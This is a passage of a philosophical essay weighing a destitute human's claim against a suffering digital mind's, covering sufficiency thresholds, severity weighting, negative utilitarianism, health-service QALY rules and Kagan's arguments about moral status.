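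Nielsen thinks the shift in Shields's view is really a switch between two sets of reasons, a strong reason to bring people up to the threshold and weaker reasons, such as fairness, that apply above it. Shields would then have to say how these compare. If he weighs the strong reason against the others, it becomes one consideration among many, which Nielsen thinks gives up what makes the view sufficientarian. If he gives the strong reason absolute priority, the view faces the usual objections to doing so. Vandamme is more sympathetic and reads Shields's view as deliberately partial, identifying one kind of injustice and needing a further principle to complete it.

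If we measure both subsistence and escape from agony by well-being, neither several lines nor a shift can put subsistence first. As long as a point of well-being never counts for less lower down the scale, the digital mind's gain counts for at least as much as the human's. To put the human first, we would need a separate line for subsistence, measured in food and shelter, and a rule that a shortfall there outweighs a shortfall in well-being. We could just as easily write the opposite rule, and the idea of "enough" doesn't favour either. The obvious reason to care so much about subsistence is that people suffer and die without it, but if that is the reason, the measure of well-being already includes it.

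The order "agony first" needs fewer extra assumptions, but it is still somewhat arbitrary. Benbaji quotes an objection from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who sees a smooth range of better and worse lives and asks why the line should be at one point and not slightly higher or lower. Benbaji replies that other moral categories work the same way. On a popular view, a being is a person if certain capacities are strong enough, and a slight difference in those capacities can determine whether killing it is murder. He argues that being badly off could also be all or nothing, even if we don't yet know where the boundary is.

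This reply works best when the threshold is the neutral point, because the difference between a year that is bad for a being and one that is good for it is real for any mind that can fare well or badly. A threshold of 25 has no comparable meaning. But the reply shows only that such a threshold could exist, and someone with a budget to spend still has to know which side of it a person is on.

### Indifference above the line

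Paula Casal divides the sufficiency view into a positive thesis, that it is important that people live above some threshold, and a negative thesis, that principles such as equality and priority don't apply above it. She objects to the negative thesis. In an example that Knight cites, everyone has enough, but some people inherit contacts, advantages and opportunities from wealthy families while others inherit almost nothing. This still seems deeply unfair. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

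Her objection is especially serious if we draw the line at neutral, because the destitute human then counts as having enough. Suppose that no one is below 0 and we can raise either the human from 10 to 30 or a super-beneficiary from 1,000 to 1,021. If no priority applies above the line and we simply add up benefits there, the super-beneficiary comes first, because it would gain 21 rather than 20. A view meant to protect the badly off would then favor Nozick's utility monster over a destitute human.

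Nielsen defends indifference above the line by questioning whether very high numbers make sense. Suppose a person who has enough is at 5, which includes good health, decent housing, education and control over their own life. He says it is meaningless to speak of someone at 1,000, who would have to have all of these goods 200 times over. People can have 200 times as much money, but that is a different kind of inequality. This is a reasonable point about humans, but it is much weaker for super-beneficiaries, whose speed or intense pleasures could put them that far ahead.

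Sufficientarians can reply more convincingly by giving up the negative thesis. Knight notes that most recent sufficientarians give absolute priority to providing enough, and can then let equality or priority decide how to distribute benefits above the line. With this change, the human at 10 comes before the super-beneficiary at 1,000 whenever nobody below the line needs the money.

### What a small benefit can demand

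Knight argues that this more moderate view is still excessive. If the threshold is 100, it ranks two people at 100 each above one person at 200 and another at 99, so a benefit of 1 to one person justifies a loss of 100 to another. The same benefit would justify the loss even if ten people, or several billion, each lost 100.

If the line for having enough is at neutral, the human could be the one who loses. Suppose the human is at 60 and the digital mind at -1, and we could bring both to exactly 0. Everyone would then have enough, so on this view we should take 60 points from the human to give 1 to the digital mind. Adding a principle of priority above the line doesn't change this because, as Knight points out, such principles apply only after we have dealt with everyone below the line.

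Crisp's restriction to nontrivial benefits would block the example if a gain of 1 is trivial. But as Knight replies, the smallest nontrivial benefit may be only slightly larger than the largest trivial one. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could turn a benefit that counts for almost nothing into one that outweighs any loss above the line. Crisp accepts that his principle would favour a gain of 2 for one person just below the line over gains of 74 for a whole group just above it. He thinks this ranking is less implausible once we recognise that compassion applies only to the person below.

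Knight prefers "weighted sufficientarianism", on which benefits below the line count for more but other considerations can still outweigh them. He warns that the weights have to be moderate. If each point counts 101 below his threshold of 100 and 1 above it, an outcome with two people at 100 scores 20,200, while one with a person at 200 and a person at 99 scores 20,199, so the first outcome still ranks higher, which is the objectionable result.

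In the standard case with a line at 25, even a weight of 101 has little effect, making the human's gain worth 1,520 and the digital mind's 2,020. No weight can make the digital mind's gain count for more than four-thirds as much as the human's, because 15 of the human's 20 points are also below the line. With the same weight and the line at 0, the digital mind's gain would count 101 times as much. Moving the line from 25 to 0 therefore has a much larger effect than any choice of weight with the line at 25.

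Knight acknowledges that weighted sufficientarians must specify a threshold, a rule for giving priority to the worse off, and a weight for reaching the threshold that can be compared with that priority. He adds that they must also justify giving the threshold special weight at all. This is a serious burden in a conflict between a human and a digital mind, since those choices largely determine the verdict.

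### Minds that can never reach the line

A developer might build a mind whose well-being can never rise above -30. If we cared only about how many beings have enough, we would never help this mind, because no help could bring it to the threshold. But raising it from -50 to -30 is a gain of 20 whether or not it can rise further. Benbaji holds that people who can't reach the threshold keep their moral claim, and we wouldn't refuse pain relief to someone with an incurable illness just because they would remain badly off. So the permanent limit on the mind's well-being gives us no reason to prefer the human.

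*How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that isolated examples have misled Crisp and Benbaji, because small costs and benefits inevitably add up to large ones. Rare diseases and accidents will always leave some people below the threshold. If even a slight improvement for them outweighs any benefit to people above it, we will spend all our spare resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody else will ever have more than the minimum. A single digital mind that money can barely help could have the same effect, as it could under leximin.

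Crisp could answer that a minute improvement is trivial and so has no priority. But suppose each payment raises the digital mind by a hundredth of a point. Each improvement is trivial, yet 2,000 of them would take it from -50 to -30. The digital mind then has absolute priority if we decide on the whole programme at once, but none if we decide payment by payment. How a budget is divided into payments shouldn't matter this much.

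Squaring the shortfalls handles the case better, as long as reducing them is weighed against other benefits and doesn't get absolute priority. With the threshold at 25, giving a hundredth of a point to the digital mind at -50 reduces its squared shortfall by about 1.5, far less than the human's reduction of 225. Even if the digital mind were at -1,000, the reduction would be only about 20.5. Starting from -50, all 2,000 payments together would reduce its squared shortfall by 2,600, but they would cost 2,000 times as much as helping the human.

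For minds like these, the easiest way to reduce the shortfall would often be to delete them. Deleting the digital mind at -50 would remove its whole shortfall of 75, far more than helping it would. Similarly, average poverty among people can fall when poor people die. To avoid this, we have to compare shortfalls only among beings who exist whichever option we choose. A mind that can never rise above -30 might still be better off if its operator shut it down, but that would depend on the mind's own interests, not on how many beings are below the line.

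## Weighting the severity of suffering itself

Priority weights and sufficiency thresholds apply to a being's overall level, in which good things offset bad ones, while severity weights apply only to the suffering. The human in the standard case is at 10, but that could be 40 points of goods, such as friendship and family, minus 30 points of suffering from hunger and worry. Suppose the digital mind has no goods, so that its -50 is all suffering. A prioritarian compares 10 with -50, a gap of 60, while someone who weights severity compares 30 points of suffering with 50, a gap of 20. The human's claim is therefore much closer in strength to the digital mind's when severity is weighted.

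We can apply the exponential curve from the priority view to suffering alone, with *b* again at 0.02. Reducing the human's suffering from 30 to 10 then counts for 30.0, and reducing the digital mind's from 50 to 30 counts for 44.8. The digital mind still comes first, but its relief counts 1.5 times as much as the human's, compared with 3.3 times on the priority view. A larger gain for the human can also outweigh the digital mind's relief, which was impossible on the priority view with the same *b*. If goods count at face value, removing all 30 points of the human's suffering and adding 4 points of goods is enough.

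These figures assume that the help relieves the human's suffering. If it left the suffering at 30 and gave the human 20 more points of goods, it would count only 20, and someone who cared about nothing but suffering would count it as zero. The split itself also matters. A human with 100 points of goods and 90 of suffering is at 10 too, but their relief would count 2.2 times as much as the digital mind's. (The split and all the verdicts drawn from it are illustrations, like the standard case itself.)

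### Amounts and intensities

A person may not be able to have 30 points of suffering and 40 points of goods at the same time. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) follows the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld in defining suffering as an overall bad feeling at a given moment. Someone with a mild ache during a pleasant evening isn't suffering in this sense, because they feel good overall. If the human's hunger and pleasures were mixed evenly through the year, every moment would feel slightly good overall, and there would be no suffering to relieve.

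A poor person's year is rarely that steady. The months before a harvest may be terrible and the months after it fairly good. The table shows three years that each average 10, with 40 points of goods and 30 of suffering. In each case the help removes 20 points of suffering, and *b* is 0.02.

| Year | Value of the relief |
|---|---|
| Human: goods and suffering mixed evenly | 30.0 |
| Human: six months at -60, six at 80 | 45.7 |
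| Human: three months at -120, nine at about 53 | 110.0 |
| Digital mind: all year at -50 | 44.8 |

In the first row, the hunger counts as suffering even though the human feels fine overall, which it would not under Vinding's definition. In the other two rows, the human has priority because their worst months are worse than anything the digital mind goes through. A yearly average doesn't show this, so applying a severity-weighted view requires information about how the suffering is spread over time.

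As Vinding defines it, the view is close to momentary priority applied to very short periods. Unlike this view, momentary priority also favours a being at 10 over a being at 80, although neither is suffering.

### Why suffering might count for more

Mayerfeld argues that relieving suffering matters more than creating equally intense happiness. In an example that the Center for Reducing Suffering cites, he compares anaesthesia, which spares surgical patients agony, with a harmless drug that would give people who are already fine a joy as intense as that agony. Providing anaesthesia seems much more important than handing out the drug. Mayerfeld also gives extra weight to intense suffering, so a short agony can matter more than a long ache that adds up to the same amount of suffering.

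The anaesthesia example is relevant when the money would relieve the digital mind's suffering but only add pleasures to the human's life, or when the competing claimant is a super-beneficiary seeking more bliss. It doesn't help us choose between two sufferers.

Vinding also asks how long a period of the worst possible suffering people would accept in exchange for ten years of the greatest possible happiness. Many people would refuse any amount. He thinks that those who would accept a whole day are among the most willing, and even they want about 3,650 days of happiness for each day of suffering. This is good evidence about the trade-offs people would make, but they are guessing about two states that most of them have never experienced.

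Evolution is an obvious explanation for these answers. An animal can lose all its future offspring through one injury but gains much less from one meal or mating, so pain may have evolved to be stronger than pleasure. If that is the whole explanation, the same difference might not exist in minds that engineers design. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to the argument that the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense, and so morally symmetrical. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, accepts that happiness and suffering seem fairly symmetrical as processes a computer could run. But he denies that equally strong pleasures would matter as much, because he thinks preventing suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not.

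Tomasik's position seems defensible, since the anaesthesia example already assumes that the joy and the agony are equally intense. But anyone who relies on Vinding's trade-off can't assume that the 3,650-to-1 ratio applies to digital minds, whose pleasures might be far stronger than ours.

### Suffering that nothing outweighs

Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of any good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) uses "negative utilitarianism" for theories that judge acts by their consequences and give suffering more weight than happiness, and he sorts these theories by strength. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even a pinprick. On the lexical threshold version, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain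 point. The weak version only gives suffering a higher weight.

A lexical threshold would settle the standard case if it fell in the right place. If the threshold is at 40 points of suffering, the digital mind is beyond it at 50 and help would bring it back to 30. The human, at 30, never reaches it. The digital mind would then come first even if the human could gain thousands of points. With a threshold at 60, neither being is beyond it and we would need another rule. (The choice of line matters as much here as it does for sufficientarians.)

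Vinding defends a threshold that depends on the sufferer's own judgement. His "principle of sympathy for intense suffering" applies when someone, even briefly, finds their suffering unbearable, meaning that they couldn't consent to it however hard they tried, and believes that no good could outweigh it. He holds that we should minimise such suffering before doing anything else.

One of Vinding's examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who lost much of his hands, eyes and ears in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart later said he had a very good quality of life, but also held that no amount of happiness could outweigh what he had been through. A critic might reply that someone in ecstasy could feel just as sure that their joy outweighs any suffering. Vinding doubts that such states exist. If they do, he thinks we should side with whoever is worst off.

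This threshold has an advantage for digital minds because it doesn't require a shared scale of well-being. But training could distort the judgements it relies on, just as it could distort a test of contentment. Taken literally, the principle would also exclude a mind too simple to form such judgements, however badly it felt. The people in famine who are closest to death might meet both conditions, but the human in the standard case probably wouldn't. We can't tell whether the digital mind would, because -50 measures how bad its year is, not what the mind thinks about that year.

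Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what sufferers say. One premise is that some suffering is so deep that no number of slightly bad lives would be worse. The other is that adding any number of happy lives makes things worse overall if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. If we replace those slightly bad lives with deeply tormented ones, which are at least as bad together, the result is still worse. So no number of happy lives can compensate for the torment.

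As outlined, the argument also needs some general principles for comparing populations. Its first premise will appeal only to people who already doubt that small harms add up to a great one. The argument also concerns adding new lives, so it doesn't directly settle which of two existing beings to help, or how deep the suffering must be.

### A sharp break in a smooth scale

Ord's main objection to lexical thresholds is that suffering seems to come in small steps. He imagines a million people in extreme agony, then repeatedly reduces the intensity by a barely noticeable amount until each person feels only a pinprick. If no step makes the suffering infinitely less bad, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks. He then reduces the number of people from a million to one in the same way. A happy year can surely outweigh one person's pinprick, so some much larger amount of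 happiness should outweigh a million people's agony.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion must accept one of three claims. The first is that a barely noticeable increase in intensity can make suffering infinitely worse, and the second is that one extra pinprick can. The third is that beyond some point, no amount of further happiness could add even a certain tiny amount of value. Ord finds all three very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

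*Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with scalding water. We can cool the water a little at a time until it is a slight inconvenience, and a defender of the threshold has to say at what point the suffering can be outweighed. The post also quotes a reply by the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who suggests that each additional amount of happiness may be worth less than the last. Suppose the first happy year is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. The total never reaches 2, so no number of happy years can outweigh suffering with a badness of 2 or more, even though the scale of suffering has no sudden jump.

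This is a good reply to the demand for a sharp break, though it amounts to accepting Ord's third option. It resembles the upper bound on gains in the exponential form of the priority view. Whether the value of happiness shrinks this way is a separate question.

A defender could instead place the break at the point where the sufferer can no longer consent. This is less arbitrary than choosing a number, but the ability to endure something probably also fades gradually, and it's hard to believe that the first unbearable moment is infinitely worse than the one before it. A weight that rises steeply but continuously avoids this problem and still counts agony as far worse than discomfort.

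Ord has a different objection to weights. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each affects their well-being. If suffering matters ten times as much as happiness, the trade is morally bad even though it is good for everyone. Ord thinks any view that weights suffering more heavily has to measure the two this way, because they have no natural common unit. If we used moral importance as the unit, a unit of suffering would by definition matter as much as a unit of happiness.

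In the standard case, the human's year contains 40 points of goods and 30 points of suffering. With *b* at 0.02, the suffering has a weight of 41, slightly more than the goods, so the view treats the year as bad overall even though it is good for the human.

In a review of Ord's essay, the website Socrethics agrees that happiness should be allowed to compensate for suffering within one person's life, but defends giving suffering extra weight when the happiness would go to someone else. This seems right, and it is enough for a choice between a human and a digital mind. We can let each being weigh its own good and bad experiences and still give extra weight to the more severe suffering when we decide whom to help.

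Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats and without mentioning publications that challenge them. For example, Ord writes that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism, but Vinding quotes Knutsson's list of academic philosophers who have supported some version of it. But the list doesn't rebut the arguments about small steps or harmful trades.

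### How health services weight severity

Health services already give extra weight to severity when they decide which treatments to fund, though they measure it very differently from Mayerfeld or Vinding. They use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in perfect health. A state as bad as being dead scores zero on the quality scale, and worse states get negative numbers.

Severity can mean absolute or proportional shortfall. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs a patient stands to lose because of their condition. The *proportional shortfall* is that loss as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise have had left. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a 20-year-old who would have lived to 80 in full health (60 QALYs) but will now live to 70 at half quality (25 QALYs). The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall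 is 35/60, or about 0.58.

| Country | Measure of severity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| England | Whichever shortfall gives the higher weight | A QALY counts 1.2 times from 12 QALYs or 0.85, and 1.7 times from 18 QALYs or 0.95 |
| Netherlands | Proportional shortfall | Maximum of €20,000 per QALY from 0.1 to 0.4, €50,000 from 0.41 to 0.7, and €80,000 from 0.71 |
| Norway | Absolute shortfall | The more severe the condition, the higher the acceptable cost |

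The English rule comes from NICE, the institute that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, which cuts the 20-year-old's absolute shortfall from 35 QALYs to about 13, so each QALY they gained would count as 1.2 QALYs. In April 2026, NICE raised its standard limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At the top severity weight, it could accept a cost of £42,500 to £59,500 for each unweighted QALY.

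In the Netherlands, the Zorginstituut advises the health minister on which medicines basic insurance should cover. Its highest limit is four times its lowest, so severity can make a much bigger difference there than in England. The Zorginstituut's *Ziektelast in de praktijk* defines proportional shortfall on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (loss of all future health).

Norway weighs severity together with a treatment's benefit and its use of resources. *På ramme alvor*, a report by a Norwegian government working group, compared four measures of severity, including one that also counted good years the patient had already lost, and recommended absolute shortfall. The government then proposed that services could spend more on a condition the more severe it was and the more the treatment helped. This principle has no cut-offs like England's. *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for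 alle*, a parliamentary report on the latest white paper, repeats that Norway has a special obligation to people with the most severe conditions.

All three measures depend only on a patient's future, so a patient who has had 60 wonderful years gets as much weight as one who has always been ill, if both have the same amount to lose.

Such rules have some public support, though it is conditional. In 2025 NICE commissioned four workshops with 30 members of the public, 23 of whom attended all four. Many accepted from the start that treatments for severe conditions should get extra weight. They became more cautious after learning that money for a new treatment comes out of other care, and many decided that NICE should use the weighting sparingly and for highly effective treatments. They also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some wanted a sliding scale. Their objection is understandable, since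 a patient whose proportional shortfall rises from 0.949 to 0.951 gets a weight 42% higher. This jump is a milder version of the sharp break that Ord objects to.

Twenty-three people are too few to show what the public thinks or whether 1.7 is the right weight. NICE plans a large representative survey to test the weights and is making no immediate changes.

### One week in torment

None of these rules covers digital minds, so we are extending them ourselves. Suppose a digital mind will run for one week at -50, and would have spent it at 100 without the torment. We count a year at 100 as one QALY, although QALYs measure health and not well-being in general. The mind's absolute shortfall is 150 points for a week, or 0.029 QALYs. Its proportional shortfall is 1.5. Wailoo notes that proportional shortfall can exceed 1 when a condition is worse than death.

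For comparison, take a 30-year-old human who could have lived another 50 years at 100 but will live only 20 more at 10 because of poverty. Without discounting, they lose 48 of 50 QALYs, a proportional shortfall of 0.96.

The human's condition is more than 1,600 times as severe as the digital mind's if severity means absolute shortfall, as in Norway, but the digital mind's is worse if it means proportional shortfall. The Dutch limits would treat the two alike, because both are in the highest band. The English rule would also give both the same weight, 1.7, because it uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

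Even the highest weight adds little to the value of relieving a mind with only a week left, because it multiplies a benefit that lasts only that week. Ending the mind's torment completely would gain 0.029 QALYs, which count as 0.049 after weighting. At NICE's upper limit, that would justify spending about £1,700.

We also have to decide how long the digital mind would otherwise have run. We can take a patient's normal lifespan from national statistics, but a program's may depend on its operator's plans. If the mind would have run for 50 good years but the torment causes its deletion after a week, it loses just over 50 QALYs and is worse off than the human by the absolute measure too. If the operator always intended to delete it after a week, it loses 0.029 QALYs. A plan to delete the mind therefore weakens its claim, as it does on a strict lifetime view. Weighting felt suffering directly,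 as Vinding does, avoids this problem.

Shortfalls also distinguish poorly between torment and painless death. If the operator deleted a happy mind with one week left, the mind would lose that entire week, a proportional shortfall of 1. The English and Dutch rules would put this deletion in the same band as the week of agony.

The health rules also depend on how people value different kinds of harm. In August 2026 NICE recommended a new set of quality-of-life scores for its standard questionnaire. NICE reports that when researchers applied the new scores to past decisions, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59% for medicines that didn't extend life, such as treatments for migraine, and fell by 12% for cancer medicines. NICE warns that the 59% figure rests on only 11 estimates. Still, a change in scoring can shift money between relieving symptoms and extending life without any change in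 the severity weights.

### Deprivation that doesn't hurt

Extreme hunger is painful, but much of the harm of poverty isn't felt as pain. A child who has too little to eat may grow up with fewer abilities and never know what they have missed. A family may stay near home because they can't afford to look for work elsewhere. If severity means felt suffering, these losses count only to the extent that they cause distress.

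Early death is the most serious omission. A child who dies at three and would have lived to 80 in full health loses 77 QALYs, a proportional shortfall of 1. Any health rule based on these measures would treat that as extremely severe. A view that counts only felt suffering includes the hunger and fever before death but not the 77 lost years. Vinding mentions an argument that death is bad because suffering and frustrated desires usually come with it. Grieving parents suffer too. But the death of an orphan who feels little pain would still seem a terrible loss, which is hard to explain if only suffering counts.

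The public seems to use a broader idea of severity. Participants in the NICE workshops named pain, suffering and fatality most often. Some ranked dementia low because they thought patients were unaware of their decline, while others ranked it high because of what families go through. People could similarly disagree about whether poverty is less severe for someone who has adapted to it.

We could define severity to include lost life and lost opportunities. The human would then have a severe claim even without much pain. But so would a digital mind facing deletion, and the view would then be about shortfalls rather than suffering.

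Giving suffering extra weight while counting good years at face value can make saving a life count as a loss. Suppose the money would save the destitute human from a painless death, giving them another 30 years with 40 points of goods and 30 of suffering in each. With *b* at 0.01, the suffering counts as about 35 points a year, so the 30 years are worth about 150, while relieving the digital mind is worth 30. With *b* at 0.02, the suffering counts as about 41 points a year, and saving the human's life is a loss of about 33. This is Ord's objection in its most disturbing form, because the human would want to live and each year would be good for them.

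Distinguishing between one life and several prevents this result. If we first let the human's goods compensate for their own suffering, each extra year is worth 10 and the 30 years are worth 300. We can then give extra weight to relieving the digital mind because its suffering is more severe, but that weight would have to be nearly seven times the value of the relief with *b* at 0.02 to outweigh the human's life.

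## Adjusting for capacity and kind

We can say that the digital mind at -50 is worse off than the human at 10 only if we place both on one scale. Some philosophers would instead compare a being's welfare with the welfare that it, or others of its kind, could have. A digital mind at 60 might then count as badly off because it could have reached 1,000, while a very simple one at 3 might count as doing well. Philosophers have mostly debated this view with animals in mind, so applying it to digital minds means extending their arguments.

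### Kagan's mice

In his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Shelly Kagan argues that people have a higher moral status than animals, so the same pain matters more in a person than in a mouse. The standard case assumes the opposing view, which Kagan calls "unitarianism", that people and animals have the same status.

*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) sets out Kagan's main argument, which is about distribution. Even animals with fairly good lives are much worse off than most people, because people have deeper relationships, more valuable knowledge and other goods that a mouse lacks. If mice and people have equal status, a principle that favours the worse off must apply to this gap as it would to a gap between people. An egalitarian would want to narrow it, and a prioritarian would give extra weight to benefits for mice. A sufficientarian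 would find nearly every mouse below the human threshold. Someone who thinks well-being should match desert would point out that mice have done nothing to deserve so much less. All four views imply that we should move resources from people to mice. Kagan finds this absurd, and because he is unwilling to give up all four principles, he rejects equal status.

A unitarian could try to deny that mice are so much worse off than people. But Kagan thinks unitarians need that claim to explain why we should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, since the person has more well-being to lose.

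He also rejects the view that animals have no distributive claims, because he can't see why distribution should matter for people but not for animals. Instead he makes the strength of a claim depend on status. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, describes the sufficientarian version, which sets a much lower threshold for a mouse than for a human. A contented mouse may then have enough, while a miserable one still falls short, though by less than it would on the human standard.

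Kagan's argument concerns beings who are at a low level because they are simple, but the digital mind in the standard case is at -50 because it is suffering. The cheese example doesn't suggest that relieving its agony first would be absurd. The parallel case is a contented simple program at, say, 3. On the priority view, this program is worse off than the human at 10, and it does seem absurd to provide its small comforts while the human goes hungry.

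### Accepting that animals come first

Not everyone shares Kagan's reaction. Like Animal Ethics, Pacheco Faria (2014) argues in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals* that prioritarians should put animals first because they are the worst off. She says the same of egalitarians, and holds that both are also committed to rejecting discrimination by species.

Kagan's argument relies heavily on our finding the conclusion absurd. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, suspects that this reaction is a bias of the powerful. An emperor in ancient China would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Ouyang thinks the bias is stronger towards animals, because humans have even more power over them and find it harder to empathise with them. It is also harder to correct, because animals can't petition, boycott or revolt as oppressed people can.

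This weakens Kagan's argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is false, since a biased judge can still be right. The warning about bias applies at least as well to human judgments about digital minds, whose owners could copy, sell or delete them and train them not to complain. If superhuman minds ever held power over humans, their feeling that human claims were trivial would deserve the same suspicion.

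### Who can gain more

Brouwer and van der Deijl accept that mice are worse off than people but deny that we would have to redirect many resources to them. Suppose we can spend $10 on a malaria net for a person or on cheese for a mouse. The net may do far more good, because a person has a wider range of well-being than a mouse. A prioritarian gives each unit of well-being more weight when it goes to the mouse, but the mouse has fewer units to gain. We also may not know how to help the mouse, since the cheese could disturb its habitat.

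They add that humans can probably suffer more than mice, partly because we remember past suffering and anticipate more of it. The worst-off humans may therefore be worse off than any mouse, and a prioritarian would put those humans first for that reason.

The first point resolves the case of the contented program. Suppose its simple design means it can never rise above 5. With *b* at 0.02, raising it from 3 to 5 counts for 1.8, while raising the human from 10 to 30 counts for 13.5. The human's gain counts for about seven times as much, so the human comes first, and we didn't have to lower the program's status to get this result.

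Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that their reply may not work for sufficientarians. If the threshold is 25 for everyone, the contented program can never reach it. A sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to beings below the threshold would then put the program's two points before any benefit to a human at 30. Kagan's objection is strongest here, and a sufficientarian seems to need either a lower threshold for simple minds or a priority that is less than absolute.

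The argument about gains works against humans, as it did against the mice, when the digital mind has a wider range than ours. Suppose a superhuman digital mind is already at 60, and the same money would raise it by 200 or the human by 20. On the priority view with *b* at 0.02, its gain counts for 14.8, slightly more than the human's 13.5. Any gain of more than about 113 points would be enough to outweigh the human's. The point about suffering also reverses, because such a mind might be able to sink far below the worst human life.

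Higher status would strengthen the superhuman mind's claim further. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that Kagan counts the same capacities twice, first when they increase what a being has at stake and again when they raise its status. If a mind could gain ten times as much as a human and also had ten times the status, its gain would count a hundred times as much as the human's. They also imagine a villain who forces us to give a fixed amount of pain to either a human or an animal, who will immediately forget it. It is hard to see why the human's ability to appreciate art should matter to this choice. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a digital mind that can appreciate things we can't.

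### Denying the gap

Tatjana Višak rejects the first step of Kagan's argument. In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, she argues that beings of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities. Faria (2024) sets out Višak's reasons in a review of the book with the same title. A solitary animal doesn't seem worse off than a social one merely because it has no friends. On many theories of welfare, such as those based on pleasure or satisfied desires, a satisfied pig can be doing as well as a satisfied human. Višak also argues from evolution. Pleasure and pain help animals of every species choose among the options open to them, so she thinks their range is probably similar across species too.

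In earlier work, Višak used distributive principles to test theories of welfare. Suppose a theory puts a mouse's welfare at 9 out of a possible 10 and a human's at 10 out of a possible 100. A prioritarian who accepts the theory would rather benefit the mouse than give the human an equal benefit, although the mouse's life could hardly be better. Višak concludes that a theory that predicts large differences of this kind must be false. Kagan would instead keep the theory and give the mouse a lower moral status.

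They can't both be right, and Višak's inference seems backwards. How good a mouse's life is should depend on facts about the mouse, and we shouldn't change our estimate because we dislike what we would owe it. Her evolutionary argument is better, though Faria objects that animals differ in their senses and nervous systems, so their pleasures and pains might differ in intensity too. Research on whether intelligence makes pleasures and pains more intense has had mixed results.

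If digital minds had the same capacity for pleasure and suffering as other beings, none could be a super-beneficiary by feeling more intense pleasure, and a level of -50 would be equally terrible for every kind of mind. But natural selection didn't shape digital minds, and an engineer might give one a far wider range of pleasure and suffering than it needed to make choices. The evolutionary argument therefore gives little reason to think that their capacity equals that of other beings.

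Beings with equal capacity for welfare at each moment can also differ in lifespan. Višak holds that a longer life gives a being a greater capacity for welfare overall, so a cat is worse off than a human who is equally happy from day to day. She doesn't think this should trouble egalitarians, because we can't extend the natural lifespan of cats. Faria replies that if we could give the least endowed beings a greater capacity for welfare, concern for the worse off might require it. The point comes from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who considered the possibility of radically enhancing animals.

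An ordinary update may be enough to enhance a program. Suppose an update would raise the contented program from 3 to 100, at the same cost as helping the human for a year. With *b* at 0.02, the program's gain would count for 40.3, three times the human's gain. A prioritarian could object that such a drastic update replaces the program with a new mind. If so, the original program gains nothing, and the case for the update depends on the disputed question of whether there is any reason to create happy beings. But a series of small updates might preserve the program's identity, in which case the objection would fail.

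### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett points out that Kagan could be objecting to either of two claims. The first is that we should, in practice, spend a great deal on mice. Unitarianism doesn't imply this, for much the same reasons that Brouwer and van der Deijl give. The second is that the gap between mice and people is morally objectionable at all. Crummett agrees that this seems absurd, but argues that Kagan's own view has implications that seem just as absurd.

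In a fantasy world where elves live for centuries and humans with similar psychological capacities live for about eighty years, the two have roughly the same status on Kagan's view. The humans are much worse off, because each of them gets far less good life. Egalitarian, prioritarian and desert-based principles would all imply that governments there should favour humans heavily over elves. Readers of fantasy don't react as if this were right, and writers who include such discrimination in their stories usually expect readers to disapprove of it.

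Crummett imagines an elven philosopher who has read part of Kagan's book. The elf reasons that equal status would oblige elves to favour humans heavily, and that elves clearly have no such obligation, so humans must have a lower status. Kagan reasons the same way about mice, but few humans would accept the elf's conclusion.

Crummett rejects one explanation, that distributive claims arise only within a species. If elves lived longer because their society had given them the resources for long lives and denied these to humans, the gap would be clearly objectionable. He thinks our reactions differ because we tend to care less about gaps that nature produces than about gaps that people produce. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it, while a similar gap between people with good and bad genes bothers us much less.

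Philosophers disagree about whether this tendency is justified. Luck egalitarians want to remove disadvantages that people can't control, whatever their source, so they would worry about the elves. Social egalitarians want people to live together as equals without oppression, and they object to a gap mainly when it comes from an unjust hierarchy or helps maintain one. Crummett doesn't need to settle this disagreement. If the tendency is justified, unitarians can say the gap between mice and people is natural and so not objectionable. If it isn't, our intuitions about such gaps are unreliable, including the one behind Kagan's argument.

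His second case compares two real animals, Greenland sharks, which live for perhaps three to five hundred years, and mice, which live for one or two. Crummett supposes that they have similar psychological capacities, and says that another pair of animals could be used if they don't. The sharks might then be hundreds of times as well off as the mice. Yet if a zookeeper can improve only one enclosure, and would do much more good for the sharks, she doesn't seem to have a strong reason to choose the mice. A difference in status can't explain this, because the two animals have the same status on Kagan's view.

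This is a strong reply to Kagan, but the distinction between natural and social causes helps less with our conflict. People design digital minds and decide how to run them, so hardly anything about a digital mind's level is natural. Much human poverty also comes from human decisions. If social causes strengthen a claim, they probably strengthen both beings' claims. Although we may not mind that some people have better genes, we don't refuse food to famine victims just because a drought caused the famine. The distinction seems to matter for gaps in how good lives are, but much less for agony or starvation.

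### Doubts about separate thresholds

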